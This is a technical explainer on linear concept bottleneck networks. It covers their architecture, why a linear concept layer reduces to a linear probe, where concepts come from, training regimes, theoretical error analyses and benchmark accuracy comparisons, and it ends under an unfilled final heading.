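# Linear concept bottleneck networks: accuracy, readable weights and the limits of their transparency

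## What a linear concept bottleneck network is

A concept bottleneck network is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first scores the input on a list of concepts that people use, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then computes its answer from those scores alone. In the linear version, a large pretrained network first turns the input into numbers, and both steps are then weighted sums. Researchers build such networks so that a person can see the concept scores behind a prediction and how much each one contributed, and can overwrite a score that is wrong. Advocates also say that the design loses little accuracy and that the sign of a weight shows whether a concept raises or lowers the output.

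*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its name. Its running example is a radiologist who uses a model to help grade knee x-rays for arthritis. An ordinary network predicts a severity grade directly from pixels, so she can't tell whether the grade depends on a narrow joint space, or what it would be if the x-ray showed a bone spur. The paper's network first predicts ten clinical variables, including joint space narrowing and bone spurs, then computes the grade from only those ten numbers.

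### The parts and the formula

The computation starts in the backbone, a large pretrained network that turns an input such as an image or a text into a list of d numbers, called features and written z. A person usually can't interpret a single feature. Many recent designs keep the backbone frozen and train only the layers on top of it. A popular choice of backbone is the image encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space, where the closeness of an image and a phrase measures how well they match.

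The concept layer comes next. It is a hidden layer of k units, each named after one concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the usual arrangement as one neuron per concept, often in a linear layer on top of the lower part of a pretrained network. "Linear" means that each unit multiplies every feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The layer computes W_c z, where W_c is the matrix of weights, with k rows and d columns. The value of one unit for one input is a concept score.

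The head is the last layer, and it turns concept scores into the output. A linear head has a weight matrix W_F, with one row per class and one column per concept, and a constant b for each class. Its output for a class is a logit, the raw score of that class before a further function, the softmax, turns all the scores into probabilities. The softmax never changes which class comes first, so the analysis can stop at the logits. The whole network above the backbone is then

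y = W_F (W_c z) + b

The notation follows *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023). The paper's network for ImageNet, a photo collection with a thousand classes, has 4,505 concepts, and each class keeps between 25 and 35 non-zero weights. Such a head is called sparse, while a dense head keeps a weight for every pair of class and concept.

A concept's contribution to a logit is its weight times its score. The linear head adds these contributions to the constant to give the exact logit. In an intervention, a person replaces a concept score by hand and the model recomputes the output. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can correct its score. Koh and colleagues caution that this changes a number inside the model and supports no conclusion about what would happen to a real knee.

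Many implementations rescale the scores before the head. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (November 2026) subtracts each score's average μ over the training images, divides by its standard deviation σ, and feeds the result to a dense linear head. The head is still linear in the original scores, because a weight w on the rescaled score (c - μ)/σ acts as a weight w/σ on c, and the leftover constant -wμ/σ merges into b. Rescaling does change the size of the weights, so it can change how concepts rank by weight.

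The natural baseline is a linear probe, a single linear layer trained directly on the features, y = W z + b, with no concept layer. Every comparison measures task accuracy, which is how often the final label is right, and concept accuracy, which is how often the concept scores agree with the concept labels.

### Three designs under one name

The phrase "concept bottleneck model" covers networks that differ in where they are linear, and the differences decide which claims apply.

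The simplest design has a linear concept layer and a linear head, as in the formula above. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from a trained backbone and give each concept a direction v in feature space. The concept score is the projection of the features z onto v, computed as the dot product of z and v divided by the squared length of v. Each row of W_c is therefore a rescaled concept vector. A sparse linear head takes these scores as input. The network of Oikarinen and colleagues has the same form but learns the rows of W_c by optimisation.

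Other networks keep the linear head but compute the concept scores non-linearly. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compute the scores from the features with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They added the ReLU to stop the concept layer and the head from merging into one linear map. Contributions still add up exactly, because everything after the scores is linear, but a score is no longer a fixed weighted sum of features.

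For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a non-linear head. They computed the ten concepts with a single fully connected layer and then passed them through a small three-layer network whose first two layers have 50 units each. The effect of the bone-spur score on the grade can therefore depend on the other nine scores, and no single weight describes it. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works, also lists heads made of logical rules, graph networks and language models, though linear heads are by far the most common. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) likewise treats the linear head as the norm. One of its exceptions, the neural additive model, sends each concept through its own small network and adds up the results. Another, the mixture of linear models, computes several linear predictions and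 weights them by the probability of choosing each one.

Part of the confusion goes back to the 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues, which contains all three designs. Besides the x-ray network, it describes one that identifies bird species from 112 attributes with a linear head. In two of its three training variants, the head reads the raw concept scores, so the species logits are a linear function of those scores. In another variant, the scores first pass through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

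In all of these networks, the step from input to features remains an opaque deep network. Barbiero divides interpretable architectures into a backbone, a map from features to concepts and a map from concepts to the prediction. The constraints that make a network interpretable apply to the two maps. Someone who reads a high score for "bone spur" can work out exactly how it affected the grade, at least with a linear head, but the weights of the last two layers don't show what in the x-ray produced the score.

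Some networks also have a side channel, a path from input to output that bypasses the named concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version of their network for cases where the concept list is incomplete. With the concept layer and the head frozen, they train a second linear predictor on the raw features and add its output to the logits. Such a network is linear throughout but no longer a strict bottleneck. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly intervene on one concept when another path may carry the same information.

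### Where the concepts come from

Human labels are the oldest source. Radiologists had already graded the clinical variables for the knee x-rays. Individual crowdworkers had marked the bird photographs for 312 attributes, often inconsistently. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species, so all training photographs of a species received the same labels, whatever each one showed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues need far fewer labels, and these can come from a different dataset. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images with and without it, fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups in feature space, and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept's vector.

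Language models removed the need for concept labels. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list, for each class, the features most important for recognising it, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases that were longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name or to another phrase, and concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images. CLIP scored every remaining phrase against every training image, and the researchers trained the rows of W_c so that each unit's pattern of scores across the images resembled CLIP's pattern for its phrase. The similarity measure cubes the standardised scores, which gives the most weight to the images that match a phrase most strongly. After training, they dropped units whose similarity on held-out images was below 0.45.

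This procedure works with any backbone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a shorter one that works only when the backbone is CLIP. They take candidate words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts (a cat has whiskers), and use CLIP's encoding of each word directly as a row of W_c. In both cases, the reference for the concept is the output of another neural network, so high agreement with it is a weaker result than agreement with a radiologist.

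The remaining approach finds directions in the features first and names them afterwards. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit adds its own vector to the reconstruction. They named each unit with the word, out of 20,000 common English words, whose CLIP encoding is closest to that vector, and then trained a linear head on the units. The units pass through a ReLU, so this network is one of those with non-linear concept scores. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also starts from the features. It breaks image representations into sparse parts and classifies the approximated representation with logistic regression.

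Knab and colleagues call approaches that start from a list of concepts top-down and approaches that start from the features bottom-up. Both face the problem of grounding, which is to make each concept's score depend on the evidence a person would accept for that concept. A top-down list may include concepts that the features do not encode, and a direction found bottom-up may not match any word well.

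### Three ways to train

Independent training fits the concept layer to the concept labels and trains the head with the true labels as input, so the head receives predicted scores only when the network is in use. Sequential training fits the concept layer first, then trains the head on the scores that layer produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error.

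The number λ sets how much weight joint training gives to predicting the named concepts. As λ falls towards zero, joint training approaches ordinary training without concepts, and as it grows, the result approaches that of sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The more the task can shape the concept scores, the more room there is for leakage, which is information about the label that the scores carry beyond what the named concepts express. Knab and colleagues associate leakage above all with joint training, and they find that no training regime dominates the literature. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fix the concept layer before fitting the head, as do Oikarinen and colleagues, while *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* trains the two together.

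### From attribute classifiers to image-text models

The idea of a concept bottleneck predates the name. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits of a face, such as a moustache or eyeglasses. A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. Both stages were non-linear. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used a layer of attributes to recognise animals for which the system had a description in terms of those attributes but no training images. Their dataset paired more than 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes.

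End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than these systems. Koh and colleagues revived the idea with a method that applies to almost any network. It resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its concept. The idea spread slowly at first. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80 per cent of the works it covers deal only with images.

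Image-text models such as CLIP drove much of the later growth, and researchers who used them tended to prefer linear concept layers. Tapli and colleagues describe this as a reversion from the non-linear encoders of early work, and suspect that researchers either trusted the features to be rich in meaning already or wanted to reduce computation. However, the x-ray network of 2020 also computed its concepts with one linear layer. Its path from pixels to concepts was adaptable because Koh and colleagues retrained part of the backbone. When the backbone is frozen, a linear design can learn about a concept only in W_c.

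### A toy network

A network with two features and two concepts is small enough to work through by hand. Let the concept layer compute

c1 = z1 + z2
c2 = z1 - z2

and let the head compute y = 2 c1 - c2, with no constant. Suppose the backbone turns some input into z1 = 3 and z2 = 1. The concept scores are c1 = 4 and c2 = 2. Their contributions are 2 × 4 = 8 and -1 × 2 = -2, and the output is 6.

Substituting the definitions of c1 and c2 into the head gives y = 2(z1 + z2) - (z1 - z2) = z1 + 3 z2, which for the same input is again 3 + 3 = 6. A linear probe with weights 1 and 3 would therefore give the same output as the toy network on every input. But only the toy network lets a user intervene on a concept. A user who thinks c2 should be 0 can set it to 0, which raises the output from 6 to 8.

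With a ReLU on the concept scores, no single pair of weights on z1 and z2 reproduces the network on all inputs. For z1 = 3 and z2 = 1, both scores are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. For z1 = 1 and z2 = 3, the scores are 4 and -2, and the linear network outputs 8 + 2 = 10. The ReLU turns the -2 into 0, which reduces the output to 8.

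## Why a linear concept layer need not lose capacity

The toy network gives the same output as a linear probe with weights 1 and 3. More generally, a linear concept bottleneck can compute everything that a linear probe can, provided the concept layer has enough units and training is free to choose their weights. Capacity here means the set of functions that a network could compute with some choice of weights. It does not cover whether training finds good weights or whether the units represent the concepts they are named after.

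### Two layers, one matrix

Regrouping the network's formula gives

y = (W_F W_c) z + b

The product W = W_F W_c has one row per class and one column per feature, the same shape as a linear probe's weight matrix. Every linear concept bottleneck is therefore a linear probe with its weight matrix written as a product. Tapli and colleagues call this the "linearity problem". They find it in the post-hoc networks of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the label-free networks of Oikarinen and colleagues, and VLG-CBM, which takes its concept labels from an object detector.

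A linear concept bottleneck with k units can match a linear probe if and only if the probe's matrix has rank k or less. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can pass on. Only k scores reach the head, so the product of the head and concept-layer matrices has rank at most k. Conversely, suppose a probe's matrix W has rank r, where r is no larger than k. Then W has r independent rows, and each of its other rows is a weighted sum of those r. The concept layer can hold the independent rows, and the head can hold the weights that rebuild every row of W from them. With any spare units set to zero, the product is W.

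A matrix with C rows and d columns has rank at most min(C, d). Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so we can subtract the last class's row from every row, and its constant from every constant. The last row is then zero, and at most C - 1 independent rows remain. A freely learned concept layer with at least min(d, C - 1) units therefore has as much capacity as a linear probe. One unit is enough for a yes-or-no task or a task whose output is a single number, such as an arthritis grade.

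A common version of CLIP outputs 512 features and ImageNet has a thousand classes, so min(512, 999) = 512 concept units are enough. The network of Oikarinen and colleagues has 4,505. A linear probe on the 512 features would have 512,000 weights. A network with 4,505 concepts and a dense head would have about 6.8 million, but could compute only functions that the probe can also compute. With ten classes, nine units would be enough.

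Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer is "mathematically redundant". This is true of the map from features to logits, but a linear probe has no concept scores to overwrite. They also report that concept bottlenecks often predict less well than linear probes on the same backbone. The two findings are consistent because a linear bottleneck is always equivalent to some linear probe, but it can easily be a worse one than training on the task alone would find. This can happen when the scores are trained to match concepts, when a penalty makes the head sparse, or when the layer has too few units.

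### Too few units

If k is smaller than the rank of the best probe, the network has to drop some directions. For example, if two independent features z1 and z2 each have variance 1, and the outputs are y1 = 3 z1 and y2 = z2, the probe's weight matrix has rank 2. With a single unit, the best choice is c = z1 with head weights 3 and 0. The network then reproduces y1 perfectly but always predicts the mean of y2. Since the outputs have a total variance of 9 + 1 = 10, this leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained.

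In general, under squared error, the best layer of k units keeps the k directions along which the predicted outputs vary most. Statisticians call this problem reduced-rank regression, meaning linear regression with several outputs and a cap on the rank of the weight matrix. If the outputs vary mainly along a few directions, a layer with far fewer units than the C - 1 limit adds little error.

The bird network of Koh and colleagues classifies 200 species using 112 concepts, well short of 199. For comparison, they trained one network with a 112-unit layer but no concept labels, and another without that layer. The error rates were 17.5 and 17.3 per cent respectively, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. However, they retrained the backbone in both cases, so its features could adapt to the narrow layer, which the features of a frozen backbone cannot do.

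*Concepts from Representations* varies the number of concepts and averages accuracy over the bird photographs and two collections of small images, one with ten classes and one with a hundred. Accuracy is reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stops rising at 300, and the number needed does not depend on the number of classes. A freely learned layer would need only nine units for ten classes, but this method chooses its concepts for how well they rebuild the image representation, whatever the task. The layer therefore probably has to carry most of the representation before it includes the few directions the head needs.

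### When the names fix the rows

The capacity result assumes that training picks W_c to suit the task, but most linear designs prevent this. Yuksekgonul, Oikarinen and their colleagues, for example, fix the concept layer before training the head, so the rows of W_c cannot adapt.

When the concept rows are fixed, their directions matter more than their number. Each row of W_F W_c is a weighted sum of concept rows, so the network can match a given probe only if every row of that probe, after subtracting the last class's row, lies in the span of the concept rows.

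Suppose there are three features, z1, z2 and z3, and two concepts, c1 = z1 and c2 = z2. If two species differ only in z3, their photographs get identical concept scores, and no head, linear or non-linear, can separate them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which studies how to transfer linear probes between models, states the general result that if k probes form the rows of a matrix, the feature changes that none of them detects are exactly the matrix's kernel, the set of changes it maps to zero.

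Near-duplicate concepts can add to the rank and still leave a feature hard to recover accurately. Let c1 = z1 stand for "striped" and c2 = z1 + 0.01 z2 for "has stripes". The two rows are independent, so the rank is 2, and the head can recover the second feature as z2 = 100 c2 - 100 c1. However, this multiplies any error in either score by 100. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* similarly notes that near-duplicate probes barely enlarge the visible span. A list of several thousand phrases from a language model may therefore cover far fewer usable directions than it has phrases.

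Redundancy in the features, by contrast, makes the condition easier to meet. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider features that lie in a subspace with m dimensions, where m may be much smaller than d. If at least m concept rows are independent within that subspace, the scores determine the features completely. Recovering the features from the scores and applying the original classifier's weights are both linear steps, so the head can do both with a single W_F. If 2,048 features vary along only 300 directions, 300 suitable concept rows are enough to reproduce any linear classifier on those features. The construction works regardless of what the rows mean, and Schmalwasser and colleagues carry it out with random ones.

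All of this assumes a dense head. The 4,505 concept rows of the ImageNet network could span the feature space of any backbone with up to 4,505 features. But that network's head is sparse, so each class's row must be a combination of about 30 concept rows. Even if the concept rows together span the whole space, there may be no set of about 30 that combines to give the row a class needs.

### Exclusive-or, and what a linear probe cannot do

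To match a linear probe is a modest achievement, because there are simple functions that no linear probe can compute from the wrong features. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Take a network that looks at photographs of faces and has two concepts, "left eye closed" (c1) and "right eye closed" (c2), each either 0 or 1. A person is winking when exactly one eye is closed. A linear head would need a score w1 c1 + w2 c2 + b that is positive for a wink and negative otherwise, so it would have to meet four conditions:

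b < 0 (both eyes open)
w1 + b > 0 (left eye closed)
w2 + b > 0 (right eye closed)
w1 + w2 + b < 0 (both eyes closed)

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w1 + w2 + 2b < 0. These can't both hold, so no choice of weights works. Minsky and Papert studied limits of this kind in 1969, examining which functions particular networks could and could not represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, says that the 1969 results contributed to a temporary decline of the field.

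Adding a third unit, c12, fixes the network. This unit is 1 when both eyes are closed and 0 otherwise, and the head computes y = c1 + c2 - 2 c12.

| Left eye closed (c1) | Right eye closed (c2) | Both closed (c12) | y = c1 + c2 - 2 c12 | Winking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The head is still linear, so the non-linear step is now in computing c12. A linear concept layer can't compute c12 from c1 and c2, because a weighted sum that gives 0 when neither eye is closed, and 0 when only one is, also gives 0 when both are. The backbone has to supply a direction for "both eyes closed". This is easy for a non-linear network, since ReLU(c1 + c2 - 1) equals 1 when both eyes are closed and 0 in the other three cases.

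If the backbone supplies no direction for winks, neither the concept bottleneck nor the linear probe can detect them, so the bottleneck does no worse than the probe. If the backbone supplies the direction but the concept list omits it, the probe can detect winks, but a bottleneck with fixed rows for only c1 and c2 cannot. Adding every combination to the list soon becomes impractical, since the 112 bird attributes already form 6,216 pairs. A non-linear head avoids the long list, but its weights are not readable.

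### Has the backbone done the non-linear work?

Linear designs depend on the backbone having computed the combinations the task needs. There is reason to expect this of an image classifier because it usually ends in a linear layer, so training pushes the earlier layers towards features whose weighted sums can separate the classes. A linear concept layer just before that last layer benefits from these features. The features were not trained to separate classes outside the original training, so they may not suit those classes.

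When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head of their knee x-ray model with a single linear layer, the accuracy of the grades stayed about the same, though correcting the concepts then helped less. This is some evidence that the head needed little non-linearity, at least for predicting the grade.

The more general claim is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues define as the idea that a direction in a network's activations can represent a concept. Under this hypothesis, projecting the activations onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to them changes the network's behaviour accordingly. The strong version covers all concepts, and the weak version only some.

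The weak version has considerable support. Linear probes can read many concepts from many models. Researchers have also changed language models' behaviour in chosen ways by adding a single direction to their activations. Sparse autoencoders have recovered many directions that people can name.

There is also a theoretical argument, for language models only. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts generate text and that a model learns to predict the next token perfectly. They prove that the model's features are then approximately

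A log p(concepts | text) + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. In other words, the features are a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts. The proof needs the text and its next token together to almost determine the concepts, and it needs the probable concepts to change little from one token to another. The log-probabilities have one entry for every combination of concept values, which is over a million for twenty yes-or-no concepts, so the features must compress them heavily. To get from the formula to a direction for a single concept, Liu and colleagues also assume that the text alone almost settles which concepts are present. I would call this a reason to expect linear directions under favourable conditions and no guarantee for any particular concept.

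There is equally solid evidence against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list features that interact non-linearly, algorithms that rely on non-linear transformations, and features spread over several subspaces. They consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that if a network represented the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the sum of one vector for each number, then 2, 7, 1 would have the same representation. To distinguish them, the network needs vectors for combinations such as "7 in third place", much as the wink detector needs a unit for "both eyes closed". Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and approximated their internal states as sums of such combination vectors,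 each built from one vector for the number and one for the position. When the approximation replaced the real state, the networks still produced the right output 99.97 per cent of the time on average. Linear probes could generally identify the number in each position. Such representations suit a linear concept layer well, provided that the concept list includes the combinations and not only their parts.

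A backbone trained for one task may also leave some concepts hard to predict linearly from its features. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to grade x-rays without concept labels, then used linear probes to predict the ten clinical variables from its layers. The best probe had an average error of 0.68, on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1. The concept bottleneck networks, whose backbones had learned from the concept labels, had an error of about 0.53. Many recent designs use frozen backbones that are not trained on the concept labels.

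Selection bias is also a problem for the evidence of linearity. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a 2023 forum post by the user beren, collects informal evidence for the hypothesis but also raises the worry that people notice only linear features and miss the rest. One commenter added that researchers' familiarity with linear algebra may make every problem look linear. The objection is reasonable, because a successful linear probe shows that some information about a concept is linear but is little evidence of what the probe missed.

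Comparing a linear probe with a small non-linear network trained on the same frozen features can test a particular concept bottleneck without settling the general hypothesis. If the non-linear network predicts the concepts clearly better on new data, the backbone has not made them fully linearly decodable, and a linear concept layer will predict them less accurately than a non-linear one.

### What concept labels do to generalization error

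Two networks with the same capacity may need very different amounts of training data. Hayashi and Sawada (2023) worked out the exact large-sample error for the linear case in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*. Their network has N inputs, K concepts and M outputs, with c = Bx and y = ABx, so B corresponds to W_c and A to W_F. They point out the inputs can be the features of a frozen backbone.

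The analysis assumes that the data come from a network of this form, with true matrices A0 and B0 plus random noise. The network learns concepts and outputs jointly, using labels for both. No input may be an exact linear combination of the others, and the weights must stay within a bounded region. The learner is Bayesian, meaning it averages the predictions of all possible weights according to how well they fit the data and the prior. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, calculated for the concepts and outputs together.

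With n training examples and n large, the expected error is about λ/n. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and a network with twice the λ needs twice as many examples to reach the same error. The theorem is that

λ = (M + N)K / 2

which is half the number of weights. For classes with a softmax, M - 1 replaces M, because one of the M logits is again superfluous.

In simple statistical models, λ is usually half the number of weights, but this is not so in neural networks. In a plain linear network with one hidden layer, many pairs of matrices compute the same function, because replacing B with GB and A with AG⁻¹ leaves the product AB unchanged for any invertible matrix G. Statisticians call such a model singular, and its λ is typically smaller than half its number of weights. Concept labels remove this freedom by forcing B to equal B0. If the rows of B0 are linearly independent, A must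 then equal A0, so only one pair of weights is correct and the model becomes regular. The theorem's stated assumptions omit this independence condition. It always fails when there are more concepts than features, so the formula does not carry over to very long concept lists.

The bottleneck's larger λ comes from having to learn the concepts, and it doesn't show that the class predictions get worse. With 512 features, ten classes and 20 concepts, λ is (9 + 512) × 20 / 2 = 5,210. For a plain linear network with 20 hidden units, Hayashi and Sawada quote a formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe proved for reduced-rank regression in 2005. If the true map has the full rank of 9, the formula gives 2,304, the same as for a linear probe. The difference suggests that the bottleneck needs more than twice the data, but its error also includes mistakes about the concepts, and 5,120 of the 5,210 come from learning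 B. A fairer comparison is with a network that predicts the classes and the concepts side by side from 20 hidden units. When the true map has rank 20, as it does if the concepts are independent, the formula gives 5,210 for that network too.

The same caution applies to the follow-up paper, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, in which Hayashi and Sawada (2024) prove that leaving some units unnamed never raises the coefficient. In the example, removing the labels from ten of the 20 concepts lowers it from 5,210 to at most 4,909. But the network then has ten fewer concepts to predict, and Hayashi and Sawada acknowledge that the two networks observe different numbers of concepts.

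Both results concern joint training. The 2023 paper notes that independent training also gives a regular model, but leaves open whether sequential training does. Many of the linear networks in use are trained sequentially.

Koh and colleagues sketch an analysis that looks at the task error alone, and it favours the bottleneck. They assume that the concepts are a noisy linear function of d normally distributed inputs, and that the label is a noisy linear function of the k concepts. They then compare an independently trained bottleneck with direct regression from inputs to label. As the number of examples grows, the ratio of their excess errors, meaning the error beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most

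((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² that of the noise in the label. With 512 inputs, 20 concepts and label noise ten times as large as concept noise, the bottleneck has at most about 13 per cent of the excess error of direct regression. With equal noise the figure is 52 per cent. The gain comes from the concept labels, which tell the learner which 20 directions matter before it looks at the noisy task labels. It also depends on the assumption that the inputs affect the label only through the listed concepts. If the list leaves out a direction that the task needs, some error remains however many examples there are.

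## How accurate linear concept bottlenecks are in practice

Saying that a concept bottleneck "matches" another model means little without naming that model. Matching a linear probe on the same frozen features shows that the concept layer has kept most of the information a weighted sum can use. Matching a deeper network on those features also shows that the task needs little non-linear processing after the backbone. A fully trained network is usually the hardest to match, because its backbone has adapted to the task.

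### Against fully trained networks

Koh and colleagues compared their bottlenecks with networks that had the same backbones but predicted the label directly from the input. One was trained without concept labels. Another was trained to predict the concepts as a side task, but its label prediction did not have to go through them.

| Network | Knee x-rays: error in grade | Birds: wrong species (%) |
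|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Fully trained, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Fully trained, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2 |

The x-ray error is the root mean square error on grades from 0 to 3. Both backbones were image classifiers, with ResNet-18 used for the x-rays and their ten concepts, and Inception-v3 for the birds and their 112 concepts.

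Only the bird network has a linear head, and it was less accurate than both comparison models. Joint training reduced its deficit against the model trained without concept labels from nearly seven points to 2.4, because training on the task could then change the concept scores. The x-ray bottleneck did better than both comparison models. Its non-linear head probably doesn't explain this, since a linear head did about as well. The concept labels explain more of the advantage, because the x-ray bottleneck's lead shrinks to 0.007 against the model that also learned from them, which is within the spread between training runs. Against the same type of model, the bird bottleneck's deficit grows to 3.7 points.

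Bottlenecks did better when data were scarce or the test images differed from the training images. On the x-rays, the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the network without concept labels. Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The fully trained network then misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of test images, compared with 48.2 to 49.6 per cent for the three bottlenecks. Each concept occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor clue to the concept. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection.

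A later comparison shows that near-equal accuracy can mislead. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a standard concept bottleneck against fully trained networks on several image datasets. On bird images it scored 73.76 per cent, against 74.91 for a fully trained ResNet-18. On small images of ten kinds of clothing, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes", it scored 91.19 per cent against 92.68.

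But those eight concepts describe T-shirts, pullovers and shirts identically. A linear classifier given the true concept values scored only 60 per cent, so about 31 points of the bottleneck's accuracy came from leakage, meaning information beyond the named concepts. When Kalampalikis and colleagues restricted each class to its own concepts, accuracy fell to about 57 per cent.

### Against a linear probe on the same features

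*Concepts from Representations* compares a linear probe with several bottlenecks, all on frozen features from CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes respectively. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.80 | 70.10 | 72.14 | 77.01 |
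| Post-hoc (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 84.50 | 56.00 | 63.63 | 68.04 |
| Label-free (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 86.40 | 65.13 | 62.40 | 71.31 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.63 | 66.48 | 66.03 | 73.71 |
| Discover-then-name (Rao and colleagues) | 87.60 | 67.50 | 68.38 | 74.49 |
| *Concepts from Representations* | 88.61 | 70.03 | 72.01 | 76.88 |

The two earliest designs are much less accurate than the probe. The post-hoc network trails it by 14 points on CIFAR-100, and the label-free network by almost ten points on the bird dataset. Both have fixed concept rows and a sparse head, and either restriction can prevent a network from matching a good probe. The gaps are much smaller on CIFAR-10, where a few coarse concepts can largely distinguish the ten broad classes.

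The network in the last row nearly matches the linear probe's accuracy. This is expected, because it is in effect a linear probe on a slightly compressed copy of the features. It approximates each image's features as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, discards the remainder, and classifies the result with a linear layer. The weights in the sum serve as concept scores. A concept's weight for a class is the dot product of the concept's vector and the class's row in the linear layer's weight matrix.

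Compressing CLIP's image features and then rebuilding them barely changes its classification accuracy. CLIP can classify images without training labels by comparing their features with its encodings of the class names. Its accuracy averages 69.69 per cent over eleven datasets with the original features and 69.73 per cent with the rebuilt ones.

However, this network is only partly linear. A search procedure picks concepts separately for each image, so a score is not a fixed weighted sum of features. Accuracy was clearly lower when the researchers instead used CLIP's image-phrase similarity, which is linear in the features, as the score. This may be because CLIP encodes many phrases similarly, which makes their scores nearly the same.

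With a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, the same design averaged 86.97 per cent over the eleven datasets, against 87.38 for the probe. The probe is a linear layer on frozen features, although *Concepts from Representations* calls it an "end-to-end" model, so the small gap does not show how the bottleneck compares with a network whose backbone has been retrained. The bottleneck beat the probe on two datasets, ImageNet and the birds. It trailed by the most on skin tumours (81.39 against 83.18) and satellite images (93.31 against 94.98).

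Accuracy depended more on the backbone than on the bottleneck. On the bird dataset, moving from the smaller to the larger CLIP model raised the probe's accuracy from 72.14 to 84.54 per cent, which is more than the gap between the best and worst bottlenecks in the table.

Averages can also obscure large failures on individual datasets. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, the label-free design stays within 1.5 points of a linear probe on photographs of food and flowers. But it scores 76.08 per cent on the birds, compared with the probe's 84.36, and 72.59 per cent on photographs of monuments, compared with 88.16. The gap is largest on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from interchangeable parts, where the label-free design scores 19.80 per cent and the probe 78.80.

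Three other bottlenecks score between 80 and 81.5 per cent on the FunnyBirds images, so the images can't explain the label-free design's lower accuracy. A likely cause is its reliance on CLIP, which may recognise the parts of artificial birds poorly.

*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents one of the three successful designs and reports gains of 1.0 to 7.4 per cent over earlier bottlenecks with far fewer concepts. Across the eight datasets compared, this design equals or beats the probe on four and trails it by at most 4.3 points on the others. A linear bottleneck can beat a probe on new data without more capacity because concept labels or a narrower layer may reduce overfitting.

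Joint training does not guarantee good results either. The joint bottleneck in the same comparison is the most accurate model on FunnyBirds, at 81.33 per cent, but it reaches only 57.09 per cent on the real birds, about 27 points below the probe. Its results there also vary by several points between training runs, which suggests that training often settles on poor weights.

### Against a deeper network on the same features

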